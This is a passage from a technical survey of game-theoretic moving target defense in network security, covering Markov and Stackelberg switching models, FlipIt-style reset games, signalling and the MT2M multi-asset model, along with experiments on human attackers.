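Different switching patterns can give each configuration the same long-run share of time. In the two-configuration example, a defender who draws each period's configuration independently switches from PHP to Python with probability 0.6 and from Python to PHP with probability 0.4. If the defender halves both probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.2, PHP is still live 40% of the time, but the system switches half as often.

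Switching less often helps an attacker who sees which configuration was live in the previous period. After a period of PHP, there is now a 70% chance that PHP stays live, so the attacker uses the PHP attack and the defender expects to lose 7. After a period of Python, the attacker uses the Python attack and the defender expects to lose 4.8. The average loss is 5.68, compared with 3.6 under independent draws. A defender therefore has to weigh the saving from switching less often against the information this gives the attacker.

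A defender who draws each configuration independently also ignores differences in switching cost between pairs of configurations. Switching to PostgreSQL with Python costs 2 from PostgreSQL with PHP and 10 from MySQL with PHP, but the defender is equally likely to choose it whichever of the two is running.

Sengupta and colleagues recognise that their fixed strategy is suboptimal after the first period. They propose solving the program again in each period, using the switching costs from the current configuration. Re-solving accounts for the cost of the next switch, but not for how that switch affects the cost of later ones.

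### A Markov model

*A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) includes those later costs. Its model is a Markov decision process, in which the cost of an action and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each configuration is a state. In state i, the defender's action is to choose the probability p_ij that each configuration j comes next. The defender announces these probabilities in advance, and the attacker always learns the previous configuration, even after a failed attack.

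All configurations are equally valuable and equally hard to attack. The attacker gains 1, and the defender loses 1, if the attacker guesses the next configuration correctly. It picks the most likely one, so the defender's minimum long-run cost from state i satisfies

C(i) = min [max_j p_ij + Σ_j p_ij (c_ij + δ C(j))],

where the minimum is over the probabilities p_ij, c_ij is the switching cost and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. The first term is the attacker's chance of guessing correctly.

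Let θ_j = c_ij + δ C(j) be the total cost of moving to j, excluding the risk of attack in this period. If the defender chooses with equal probability among the k options with the lowest θ_j, its expected cost is (1 + θ_1 + … + θ_k)/k. Adding another option lowers this expected cost only if the new option's θ_j is below it. The optimal action is therefore to add options in increasing order of θ_j until the next one would not lower the expected cost, and to choose among those added with equal probability.

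Suppose the four options carry losses of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Using only the first gives an expected loss of 1, because the attacker always guesses correctly. Using the first two equally often gives 0.6, and using the first three equally often gives about 0.53. The fourth option's loss alone exceeds 0.53, so the defender never uses it and picks each of the other three with probability 1/3.

The costs C(j) are unknown at the start, so Feng and colleagues use value iteration. They first set every C(j) to zero, then repeatedly find the best action for each state and recalculate the costs. With a discount factor of 0.5, the costs settled after about eight rounds in their simulations.

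In one simulation with ten configurations, the defender sometimes moves from configuration 5 to configuration 2, at a switching cost of 0.39, but never to configuration 7, at a switching cost of 0.30. Configuration 7 has the lower switching cost, but a higher cost to defend or leave afterwards.

If every configuration offers K possible moves, each at the same cost c, the defender's average cost per period is (1 + Kc)/(K + 1) when c is at most 1. If c is greater than 1, the defender never moves, because a move costs more than a successful attack. With two configurations, K = 1 and the average cost is (1 + c)/2. Adding possible moves lowers the average cost, but by less each time. With c = 0.5, it is 0.75 for one possible move, 0.625 for three and about 0.56 for seven.

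The formula also shows what a defender gains by taking the current state into account. Suppose eight configurations form a ring, and the system can move only to either neighbour, at a cost of 0.3. A state-dependent defender always has three options, including staying put, and its average cost is (1 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.53. A defender who draws each configuration independently of the current one has an average cost of 0.65, because it can use only two neighbouring configurations. Any larger set would require impossible moves.

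Feng and colleagues compared their optimal strategy with two simpler rules on 100 random networks of 50 configurations. One rule chooses uniformly among the available moves, and the other makes moves with high switching costs less likely. The optimal strategy had the lowest average cost, and its advantage was larger when switching costs were high. The second rule sometimes did worse than uniform switching.

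### Choosing where and when to move

In these models, the system can move only at regular intervals and attacks take effect immediately. In *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, Li and Zheng (2019) instead let the defender choose how long to wait before the next move, and assume that an attack takes a random amount of time that depends on the configuration. They require every transition to have at least a small positive probability, which connects all the configurations, so the long-run average cost doesn't depend on where the system starts. They argue that the loss from this requirement is negligible if the minimum probability is small enough, and that a defender is unlikely to abandon configurations because this would make the attacker's task easier.

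Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, criticise the 2019 model for this requirement, which they say may exclude the best strategy, and for assuming that all attackers are of one type. The 2017 model of Feng and colleagues also has a single attacker type, but it allows transitions with zero probability, and its optimal strategies often use them.

Their own model, the Markov Stackelberg game, has the following parts:

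- The state is the previous configuration, i.
- The defender's action is a set of probabilities p_ij for the next configuration and a length τ_i for the next period.
- Each attacker type knows the defender's strategy and the previous configuration, and chooses the attack with the highest expected payoff for that period.
- Attack a needs a random time ξ_aj to compromise configuration j, and never succeeds if j lacks the flaw.

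If the attack succeeds before the period ends, the attacker controls the system for the remaining time, and the defender's loss grows with that time. The defender's expected cost for the period is

Σ_l π_l Σ_j p_ij E[max(τ_i − ξ_aj, 0)] L_aj + Σ_j p_ij m_ij,

where a is the attack that type l chooses, L_aj is the loss per unit of time and m_ij is the cost of moving. The defender minimises its long-run cost per unit of time. If every period has length 1, attacks are instantaneous and the probabilities p_ij are the same in every state, the model reduces to that of Sengupta and colleagues.

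The best time to move depends on whether a move costs less than the loss it prevents. Suppose an attack works on the next configuration with probability 0.4 and takes half a unit of time, after which the defender loses 10 per unit of time. Each move forces the attacker to start again, which saves the defender 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2. If a move costs less than 2, the defender should move every half unit of time, just before an attack would succeed, and if it costs more, the defender should wait as long as the model allows.

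Li and colleagues first convert the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process by dividing each period's cost by its length and adjusting the transition probabilities to match. They then solve it with value iteration. In each round, the algorithm tries a range of period lengths for every configuration. For each length, it solves a program like the Bayesian Stackelberg one to find the best transition probabilities. It stops when the estimated costs rise by almost the same amount in every state. They prove that this leads to a nearly optimal strategy. They don't need a minimum transition probability, because the defender can connect any two configurations.

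### What the experiments show

Li and colleagues tested their model on the same four web configurations, using flaws from January 2013 to August 2016. They added a cost of 2 for refreshing the system in every period, even if it stays in the same configuration. They used the altered cost of 10 for switching between the two PostgreSQL configurations instead of the original 2.

With periods of fixed length, the Markov strategy was nearly the same as the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy when α was at most 0.3. For α between 0.4 and 1.6, it moved to PostgreSQL with PHP and stayed there. Its average cost was substantially lower than the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy's.

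State-dependent moves probably don't explain this gap. In the long run, a system that settles in one configuration costs the same as one that always runs it, and the Bayesian Stackelberg model also allows that strategy. But Li and colleagues used the original program's code, including its approximation, and the code again chose uniform switching for some of these values of α. By their figures, uniform switching costs 7.25 per period before weighting, while alternating between the PostgreSQL configurations costs 7 and is more secure. The comparison therefore seems to measure the weakness of the approximation more than the benefit of the Markov model.

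In another experiment, the defender could choose periods between 0.1 and 2.6 units long. All three methods had lower costs than with fixed periods, and the two simpler ones improved most. When α was above 0.3, all three chose the maximum length of 2.6, so an even longer period might have been better. The Markov strategy alternated between the PostgreSQL configurations for α between 0.2 and 0.9. Above 0.9, switching costs were high enough that it stopped switching and stayed on PostgreSQL with Python.

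### How far to trust the scores

The 2017 payoffs use vulnerability scores, which are the same for every organisation, so they leave out differences in the harm an attack causes each one. In 2016, before the model used scores, Vadlamudi and colleagues noted that a database attack on a news site such as Reddit, which they describe as holding only non-critical data, would be worth less to an attacker than one that takes over the whole site.

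Researchers also disagree about what the exploitability score means. Sengupta and colleagues take a higher score to mean a harder attack, and so does *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020), which uses the score as the attacker's cost. Li and colleagues take a higher score to mean an easier attack. This fits the score's formula, which gives higher scores to attacks that work over the internet and need no account. On that reading, the 2017 model gives its least skilled attackers only the flaws that are hardest to exploit. The base score isn't affected, because it correctly gives easier attacks a higher value.

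Scores can also change with the version of the scoring system. *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (2026) calculates payoffs for the same flaws under versions 2 and 3 of CVSS. For one flaw, the attacker's payoff falls from 6.79 under version 2 to 1.0 under version 3, and the defender's loss falls from 7.27 to 3.06. The paper rescales payoffs to run from 1 to 10, which may exaggerate the change, but the ranking also changes, with this flaw going from a larger defender loss than another on the list to a smaller one.

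Such changes can alter the best strategy. In the two-configuration example, suppose the Python attack is worth 3 to the attacker, not 6. The defender should then run PHP 25% of the time, for an average payoff of −2.5. If it relies on the old score and runs PHP 40% of the time, the attacker chooses the PHP attack and the defender's average payoff falls to −4.

Sengupta and colleagues tested how their strategy performs if the defender misjudges the probabilities of the attacker types. Its average loss relative to the best achievable payoff was 0.061, compared with 0.88 for uniform switching. The strategy did noticeably worse only when the defender underestimated the share of script kiddies. Sengupta and colleagues didn't run a similar test for errors in the payoffs.

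In the revised edition of their 2016 paper, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues defend the scores on the grounds that security experts around the world produce them and the database is updated daily. This is a good reason to prefer them to invented numbers, and using them makes results easier to reproduce. But knowing about a flaw isn't enough to determine what a particular system is worth to the attacker or the defender. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) uses a rescaled version of the same conversion with 87,180 flaws.

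In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020), Sengupta and Kambhampati call it impractical to expect experts to supply a game's parameters in advance. They also describe the 2017 strategy as suboptimal because it ignores the current state. Their defender instead learns from repeated simulated attacks. After each one, it updates its estimates of what each combination of defence and attack is worth in the current state, then solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game with the new estimates.

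On the web application, this method did better than the 2017 strategy in both PostgreSQL configurations, the only ones the older strategy uses. The learning defender doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance, but the simulator still takes the impact of each attack from CVSS scores, so what the defender learns is only as accurate as those scores. Sengupta and Kambhampati suggest that interaction with a real system could replace the scores, though it would provide less information and less frequent feedback.

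## How often to move each asset: movement budgets and costs, 2012 to 2026

Switching configuration changes the whole system at once. A defender may also have many assets, such as encryption keys, passwords and virtual machines, that it can reset or move one at a time. Each move costs money or interrupts a service, so the defender can make only a limited number per week and has to decide how often to move each asset.

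### Fighting over one resource

Researchers at the security company RSA developed the basic model, FlipIt, after a targeted attack on the company in 2011. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014), in *FlipThem*, summarise its rules. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any time by "flipping" the resource, for a fee. Neither can see who is in control, so they sometimes pay to flip a resource they already hold. Each player's payoff is

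share of time in control − cost per flip × flips per unit of time.

If both players flip at random moments, the attacker's share of control equals its share of the flips. Suppose the defender flips twice a week on average and the attacker once, and each flip subtracts 0.1 from that player's payoff. The attacker is in control a third of the time and gets 0.33 − 0.1 = 0.23. The defender gets 0.67 − 0.2 = 0.47.

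The best timing depends on what the attacker can observe. Flipping at regular intervals works well against an attacker who learns nothing about past flips. But an attacker who learns when the defender last flipped can predict the next flip and retake the resource immediately afterwards. The defender should then draw its waiting times from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last flip gives no information about when the next will come.

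### All resources or any one

FlipThem extends the game to several resources. In one version the attacker controls the system only while it holds every resource, and in the other it needs just one. Players can flip each resource on its own schedule or flip all of them together.

Suppose each player flips each of three resources once a week on average, at random times. By the formulas of Laszka and colleagues, the attacker controls the system for the following shares of the time.

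| Timing | Attacker needs all three | Attacker needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| Both players use separate schedules | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Only the player who needs all three flips them together | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Both players flip all three together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A player that needs all three resources should flip them together, because it gains nothing from holding only two. Its opponent should use separate schedules, since each flip is then enough to break the first player's control. A defender should therefore reset all its servers at once if it has to keep every one safe, and stagger the resets if the attacker needs every one.

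Laszka and colleagues also tested a fixed budget that allowed the defender four flips per unit of time across two resources. The attacker needed both resources, and its cost to flip the first was twice its cost to flip the second. When the defender flipped at regular intervals, it did best by flipping the first resource 3.4 times as often as the second. When the intervals were exponentially distributed, any ratio between 0.9 and 5.2 worked equally well, because the attacker flipped both resources together and only the defender's total number of flips mattered.

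They then looked for a Nash equilibrium by repeatedly optimising each player's strategy against the other's. In most cases the strategies cycled, which suggests that no equilibrium exists.

### A budget of resets

Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, give each player a strict budget and let the attacker profit from every server it holds. The attacker sees each reset, while the defender never learns whether a server is compromised. A reset restores a server immediately, but an attack takes time. For server k, let

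- r_k be the value of controlling it for a day;
- τ_k be the number of days an attack takes;
- c_k and d_k be the attacker's cost per attack and the defender's cost per reset;
- m_k be the number of resets per day;
- p_k be the probability that the attacker starts a new attack right after a reset.

An attack that starts right after a reset leaves the server safe for a share τ_k m_k of the time until the next one. The payoffs per day are therefore

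U_d = −Σ_k [p_k r_k (1 − τ_k m_k) + d_k m_k]

U_a = Σ_k p_k [r_k (1 − τ_k m_k) − c_k m_k]

subject to

- Σ_k m_k ≤ B, the defender's budget of resets;
- Σ_k τ_k m_k p_k ≤ M, the average number of servers the attacker can be attacking at once;
- 0 ≤ m_k ≤ 1/τ_k, because resetting a server faster than an attack can succeed achieves nothing more.

The product τ_k m_k serves as the coverage probability, but the attacker is no longer limited to one target and can attack every server if its budget allows.

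In this model the defender can reset each server at regular intervals, even though the attacker sees every reset. The attacker's best option is either to attack immediately or to wait for the next reset, and knowing the schedule doesn't give it a better one. Uneven intervals would only hurt the defender, because a long gap gives the attacker more extra time than a short gap takes away.

For each day it spends attacking server k, the attacker earns

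ρ_k = [r_k − m_k (r_k τ_k + c_k)] / (m_k τ_k).

It attacks the servers with the highest returns first, until its budget runs out. To hold the return from a server down to a chosen level ρ, the defender has to reset it at the rate

m_k = r_k / [τ_k (r_k + ρ) + c_k].

This resembles the earlier coverage formula, with ρ in place of the common attack value. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff prove that when the defender commits first, an optimal plan exists that sorts the servers into four groups:

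- servers that the defender resets and the attacker always attacks;
- at most one server that the defender resets and the attacker attacks some of the time;
- servers that the defender resets often enough for the attacker to leave them alone;
- servers that the defender abandons to the attacker.

With ρ fixed, every server the defender resets gets the rate in the formula, except that one server in the first group may get a lower rate.

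For example, suppose two servers are worth 4 and 2 a day, and an attack on either takes one day and costs 1. The defender can make at most five resets every six days, and resets cost nothing. Resetting the first server every two days and the second every three days makes the servers equally attractive to the attacker. An attack on the first server gives the attacker one day of control, for a net gain of 4 − 1 = 3. An attack on the second gives two days of control, for a net gain of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

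This split is best against an attacker who can spend only a quarter of its time attacking. The defender then loses 1 a day, whichever server the attacker chooses. But if the attacker had enough resources to attack both servers after every reset, the defender would lose 2 + 1.33 = 3.33 a day.

Against this stronger attacker, the defender should reset the first server every 1.25 days. An attack then gains only a quarter of a day of control, worth 1, which just covers its cost, so the attacker stops attacking that server. With the few resets left, the defender can reset the second server only every 30 days, and the attacker holds it almost all the time. The defender's loss falls to about 1.93 a day. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff found the same pattern in a simulation with five servers: as the attacker's budget grew, the defender stopped defending the least valuable servers and reset the others more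 often.

### Finding the split and its guarantee

The best plan is hard to compute exactly, because changing one reset rate can change which servers the attacker has the budget to attack. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff's algorithm tries a series of values for ρ. For each value, it uses dynamic programming to assign the servers to groups one at a time, tracking each player's remaining budget. It also tries each server as the one the attacker attacks only some of the time, and each as the one with a reduced reset rate.

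The defender's cost under the resulting plan is at most

1 + (s + δ) × O(N)

times the lowest possible cost. Here N is the number of servers, s is the step between values of ρ, δ is the unit to which the algorithm rounds the budgets, and O(N) is a quantity that grows no faster than in proportion to N. Smaller steps bring the plan as close to the optimum as the defender wants, but take longer. If both steps shrink in proportion to 1/N, the running time grows as N⁵BM. That is practical for a handful of servers, but doubling their number multiplies the time by 32.

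When the players choose simultaneously and attack times are fixed, the game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, and each equilibrium is one of six types. The defender either spends its whole budget or leaves some unspent, and in each case the attacker breaks even, uses up its own budget or attacks after every reset. A game can have several equilibria with different payoffs for the defender. In some equilibria, as in Xu and Lui's model, a larger budget leaves the attacker worse off.

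### Hiding assets among addresses

Moving an asset to a new address forces the attacker to find it again, whereas a reset removes an attacker who has already broken in. *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games* (Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2016) analyses a host hidden among N network addresses. In each time step, the defender moves the host to a random address with probability λ, and the attacker probes one address with probability μ. The attacker can't see the moves, and its best strategy is to try the addresses in a fixed order, so that it never repeats a failed guess before the host has moved.

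Moving a host frequently can at most roughly double the average number of probes an attacker needs to find it. With 256 addresses, the attacker needs 128.5 probes on average if the host never moves, and 256 if it moves so often that every probe is a fresh guess. Moving also gives the attacker less time to use an address before it becomes outdated.

Maleki and colleagues measure the strength of such a defence by its security capacity. A defence has capacity c if the attacker's chance of winning within T steps is at most T/2^c, for any T up to 2^c. With a capacity of 10, the attacker has at most a 1 in 32 chance of finding the host within 32 steps.

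In the multiple-target hiding game, the attacker has to find several hosts. Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks*, give the chance that a probe finds a new host when the attacker has already found i of the K hosts:

(K − i)/(N − i).

With three hosts among 256 addresses, an attacker needs 256/3, or about 85, probes on average to find the first host, another 127.5 to find the second, and another 254 to find the third. The total is about 467, and the last host accounts for more than half of it. This assumes that a host stays found once the attacker has found it. As in FlipThem, an attacker who needs every asset faces a much harder task than one who needs any one of them.

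### Telling the attacker where the asset is

A defender that hides an asset might be expected to reveal nothing about its location. Also in 2017, the year of their Markov model of switching, Feng, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense*, showed that partial disclosure can help. They model a single asset that starts at node 0 of a network with n nodes. The defender announces the probability p_i that the asset will be at each node i after the move. The attacker then attacks the likeliest node or does nothing. An attack costs c_a, and if it finds the asset, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. The defender also pays a moving cost of

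c_d (1 − p_0)²,

where p_0 is the probability that the asset stays where it is.

Their example has three nodes, with c_a = 1/3 and c_d = 3/2. Leaving the asset in place costs the defender 1, because the attacker is certain to find it. If the defender instead places it at each node with probability 1/3, an attack would only break even, so the attacker stays away. Moving the asset still costs the defender (3/2)(2/3)² = 2/3, the lowest cost it can achieve without signals.

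A cheaper plan leaves the asset at node 0 half the time and moves it to each of the other nodes a quarter of the time. After the move, the defender names a node according to a rule that the attacker also knows:

- If the asset stayed at node 0, the defender says "0" half the time, and "1" or "2" a quarter of the time each.
- If the asset moved, the defender says "1" or "2" with equal probability, wherever the asset is.

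The attacker hears "0" a quarter of the time, and then knows that the asset is at node 0 and attacks successfully. When it hears "1" or "2", the asset is equally likely to be at any of the three nodes, so an attack would only break even and the attacker does not attack. The defender's cost is 1/4 for the successful attacks plus (3/2)(1/2)² = 3/8 for moving, which totals 5/8. The defender accepts losing the asset a quarter of the time so that it can move the asset less often.

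Both plans rely on the attacker not attacking when an attack would only break even. If it attacks anyway, the defender's cost rises to 1 without signals and to 7/8 with them, so the plan with signals is still better.

Feng and colleagues prove that signals help exactly when

1/n ≤ c_a < 1 − √(1/(2c_d)).

The first inequality means the defender has enough nodes to deter an attack by spreading the asset evenly across them. The second means the cost of moving is high enough to make the savings worthwhile. With four nodes and c_d = 6, signals reduced the defender's cost by up to 0.3.

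The result depends on the moving cost being proportional to the square of 1 − p_0, the probability of a move, so that halving this probability cuts the cost by three quarters. If the cost were proportional to 1 − p_0 itself, signals would never help. The defender's cost would change at a constant rate as p_0 rose, so its best choice would be either to stay put or to move just often enough to deter the attacker, and it can do both without signals.

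### MT2M: many assets with different values

In 2026, Kassem, Rifà Pous and Garcia-Alfaro's *MT2M* (Multiple Target Moving Target Defense Model) extended this kind of model to many assets. The model has m assets, such as databases and web services, and n nodes, which may be servers or network paths. Each asset i has a criticality r_i, a score for how much the organisation would lose if an attack reached it.

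The defender chooses a matrix of probabilities α(i, k), where α(i, k) is the share of time that asset i spends at node k. Each asset's probabilities add up to 1. The expected impact of an attack on node k is

E(k) = Σ_i α(i, k) r_i,

and the defender's total cost if the attacker strikes that node is

C(k) = E(k) + c_m Σ_i r_i N_i (1 − max_k α(i, k))².

N_i is the number of times asset i moves, and c_m is the cost of movement. The expression in brackets is the share of time the asset spends away from its main node.

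The impacts at the n nodes add up to the total criticality R, so the highest can't be lower than R/n. The defender reaches this minimum by making every node equally attractive. Perfect balance is easy because an asset can divide its time between nodes. If each asset had to stay at one node, balancing the nodes would resemble bin packing, the NP-hard problem of fitting items of different sizes into containers. Kassem and colleagues take the assets in descending order of criticality and fill the nodes one by one. Whenever an asset would take a node above R/n, the excess goes to the next node.

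For three nodes and assets with criticalities 6, 4 and 2, R/n = 4 and the procedure gives the following matrix.

| Asset (criticality) | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B (4) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C (2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected impact | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The running time grows only with m × n, the number of entries in the matrix. With c_m = 1/4 and one move for each asset that moves, the movement cost is (6/9 + 4/4)/4, or about 0.42. If every asset spent a third of its time at each node, the same formula would give 1.33.

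However, the procedure doesn't always find the matrix with the lowest movement cost. The defender could leave B permanently at node 3 and C at node 2, and let A spend two thirds of its time at node 1 and the rest at node 2. Every node would still have an impact of 4, but only A would move, and the movement cost would be about 0.17. Finding the best combination of assets to leave in place is still a packing problem, which the fast procedure doesn't solve.

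### Three scenarios and a 15% saving

Kassem and colleagues apply the model to three scenarios:

- In the constant scenario, all assets are equally critical and a node can hold any number of them.
- In the variable scenario, criticalities differ. An attack such as a denial of service, which overwhelms a node with traffic, affects everything there.
- In the single scenario, a node can hold only one asset at a time. The probabilities at each node can't add up to more than 1, so there can't be more assets than nodes. This needs a longer procedure, which places the less critical assets first.

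The simulations, each run 100 times, compared MT2M with a defender that continually moves every asset among all the nodes, based on Feng and colleagues' signalling paper, and with the MT2M team's own 2025 model, which handles several assets but treats them as equally critical. MT2M kept the expected impact as low as continual movement did, with fewer moves, and reduced the defender's total cost by up to 15% compared with static Stackelberg strategies. The size of the saving depends on the assumed cost function, which MT2M is itself designed to reduce.

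The cost function does not reward the defender for keeping the attacker's knowledge out of date. In the constant scenario with six assets and three nodes, the solution puts two assets at each node and never moves them. This balances the impacts with zero movement cost, but it is no longer a moving target defense.

Kassem and colleagues also compare the strategies by entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and find that MT2M matches continual movement. But they calculate entropy from each node's share of the expected impact, so any balanced placement gets the maximum score, even if nothing moves. That score means that no node is a better target than another on average, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker can locate a particular asset.

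### If the attacker knows what each asset is worth

In MT2M, the attacker knows the location probabilities and the total criticality but not the criticality of each asset, and so treats all assets as equally critical. In an example of the single scenario, four assets with criticalities 6, 5, 4 and 2 move among six nodes. The attacker assigns each asset the average, 17/4, and estimates the criticality of each node as follows.

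| Node | Attacker's estimate | Actual expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 2.83 |

Node 1 looks like the best target to an attacker because it always holds an asset, but 72% of the time that asset is the least critical one. Kassem and colleagues say the defender can exploit this misjudgement.

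If the attacker does know the true criticalities, the defender's expected loss doesn't change, because every node has an impact of 17/6, or about 2.83. Like the earlier maximin coverage, a balanced placement guarantees the same expected loss whatever the attacker believes, so the defender gains nothing from misleading the attacker.

An attacker who discovers an asset's current location can do more damage. If that asset is the most critical one, the defender loses 6 instead of 2.83. The model can't represent this because it doesn't link how often assets move to how long the attacker's information stays accurate.

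Errors in the defender's own estimates of asset value can also increase the expected impact of an attack. If the asset rated 2 is really worth 8, the expected impact at node 1 is about 7.2, compared with 3.8 at every node if the defender had known the true value. An attacker who treats all assets as equal would choose this node. Kassem and colleagues do not model how criticality is calculated, but suggest estimating it from the financial return on each part of the network.

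They also assume a single attacker whose behaviour doesn't change during an attack. The model lets the defender recalculate the matrix between attacks, but not respond during one.

### The companion paper

A second 2026 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Optimal Multi-Target Defense Strategies in Programmable Networking* by Kassem, Rifà-Pous and Garcia-Alfaro, treats all assets as equally critical and examines the cost of movement, c_m, more closely. It sets c_m at 1/4, the ratio of about 10 minutes of server downtime to 40 minutes of configuration work.

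With five assets and three nodes, the best plan leaves one asset in place and has each of the other four spend 5/6 of its time at one node and 1/6 at another. The expected impact is then 5/3 at every node. The defender could achieve the same balance by moving only two assets, each away from its main node a third of the time. The total time away would be the same, but the penalty would be larger because each asset's time away is squared. The penalty is 4 × (1/6)², or about 0.11, when four assets move and 2 × (1/3)², or about 0.22, when two do. In practice, moving four services may well be more disruptive than moving two, depending on the network.

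In the paper's model, the defender can also accept a slightly higher impact in return for less movement. In the five-asset example, this is worthwhile only if the assets make more than twelve rounds of moves. The printed formula for the resulting cost is correct for a single round but understates it for more than one.

In simulations with ten nodes, the total cost was about 10% lower than with one existing method and 20% lower than with another. With 40 nodes, the difference from the first method was smaller, and the second method's total cost was about twice as high.

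### Calculation or learning

Other researchers train a defender by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Kassem and colleagues cite a 2023 system that does this for moving target defense, and object that it treats all the critical assets in a network as one unit. They also object to machine learning in general, arguing that a major change to the network makes earlier training obsolete, that nothing guarantees the learned strategy is good, and that training needs a large amount of data that may not exist.

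The first objection applies to networks that change often, because MT2M can recalculate its matrix almost immediately. The second also applies partly to MT2M, whose procedure guarantees balance but not the lowest cost. Sengupta and Kambhampati's learning defender trains against simulated attacks, so it needs no existing records, but someone has to build a realistic simulator. For MT2M, the organisation must supply a criticality for every asset.

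Kassem and colleagues propose extending MT2M with reinforcement learning in future work, so that the defender could adapt to what attackers do. They also want to test whether the savings last when attackers learn too.

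## Attackers who choose imperfectly or misread the game, 2009 to 2024

In MT2M, the attacker has a mistaken view of what each asset is worth but still picks the best target according to that view. People may instead misjudge a probability, or prefer a target simply because it looks lightly guarded. Researchers have studied such choices in experiments with human players. They have used hypergames, models in which the players hold different beliefs about which game they are playing, to study attackers who misunderstand the situation.

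### Better targets more often, but not always

The most common model of imperfect choice is quantal response. If target k offers the attacker an expected payoff of v_k, the attacker strikes it with probability

y_k = e^(λ v_k) / Σ_j e^(λ v_j).

The parameter λ measures how strongly the attacker reacts to differences in payoff. When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and its behaviour approaches a best response as λ grows. Under coverage of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three servers in the running example are worth 3, 3 and 2 to the attacker. A perfectly rational attacker never strikes C, but one with λ = 0.55, a value researchers have fitted to people's choices, strikes it 22% of the time.

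The optimal coverage, (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), makes all three servers worth 2.5 to the attacker. A quantal-response attacker therefore strikes each of them a third of the time, whatever the value of λ. The defender's expected payoff is

(−3.4 − 2.85 − 7.1)/3 = −4.45,

compared with −2.85 if the attacker always chose B.

The small adjustment that breaks ties for a rational attacker barely helps here. With λ = 0.55, moving one percentage point of coverage from B to C raises the share of attacks on B only from 33% to 35%. The defender gets −4.40, compared with −2.94 against a rational attacker.

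A defender who knows λ can do somewhat better. Extra protection on a target makes attacks there less harmful and pushes some attackers elsewhere. With λ = 0.55, the best coverage is about (0.53, 0.26, 0.21), which gives the defender −4.17. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the same coverage would give −3.66, which is worse than the defender could get with coverage chosen for that attacker.

### Experiments with human attackers

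James Pita, Manish Jain and colleagues began testing allocations against people in 2009. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports their larger study, in which 218 participants played 2,960 games based on security at Los Angeles International Airport. The study compared six ways of allocating protection in four settings and varied how much of the defender's strategy participants could observe.

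The best method, later called COBRA, changes the standard calculation to assume that an attacker may choose any target whose payoff is close to the best, and protects against the choice that is worst for the defender. It also allows for anchoring, the tendency of people with limited information to treat all possibilities as about equally likely. COBRA gave the defender significantly higher payoffs than the existing methods. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) strategy, which is optimal against a rational attacker, sometimes did worse than simple baselines such as equal probabilities.

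Rong Yang and colleagues then tested quantal response in a 2011 conference paper and an extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013). The extended study used an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", in which three guards protect eight gates. Participants see the probability that each gate is guarded, the reward for opening it when it is unguarded, and the penalty for being caught. They then choose one gate.

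The main experiment used seven sets of payoffs and ten allocations for each, and between 80 and 91 people played each of the 70 games. They were paid 50 cents plus one cent for each point they won. They learned their results only at the end, so they could not adjust their choices in response.

Allocations based on quantal response did best overall. They gave the defender a significantly higher average payoff than the SSE allocation for six of the seven sets of payoffs, and a significantly higher one than COBRA for five. They beat maximin coverage, which maximises the defender's worst-case payoff, for all seven. Maximin's results varied least between participants, but it did not account for people's preference for some targets over others.

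About 67% of participants did not choose the gate that perfect rationality predicts. Quantal response gives the highest probability to that same gate, so it predicts individual choices no better. Unlike perfect rationality, it also predicts how often people choose each of the other gates, which determines the defender's average payoff.

Yang and colleagues also tested prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Its predictions were wrong for about 71% of participants, and the allocations based on it were generally worse.

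In one experiment, a gate offered participants a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. COBRA guarded it at most 5% of the time, on the assumption that attackers would avoid it, but about 10% of participants chose it, and the defender lost 6 each time they attacked it unguarded. In a further experiment, more than 10% of participants attacked certain gates with the least protection. Adding a term to the quantal-response model for the attraction of the least-protected gates improved the defender's payoff significantly when a break-in at such a gate caused a large loss.

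### To model the attacker or not

If attackers are hard to predict, a defender might do better to limit the damage from any mistake they make. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) does this with a method called MATCH. When an attacker strays from its best target, MATCH limits the defender's resulting loss to β times what the attacker gives up, where the defender chooses β. MATCH did better than quantal response in tests on 100 sets of payoffs, even after the researchers re-estimated the quantal response parameter λ from a large amount of data.

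Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of the attacker. They kept the quantal-response formula but replaced the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

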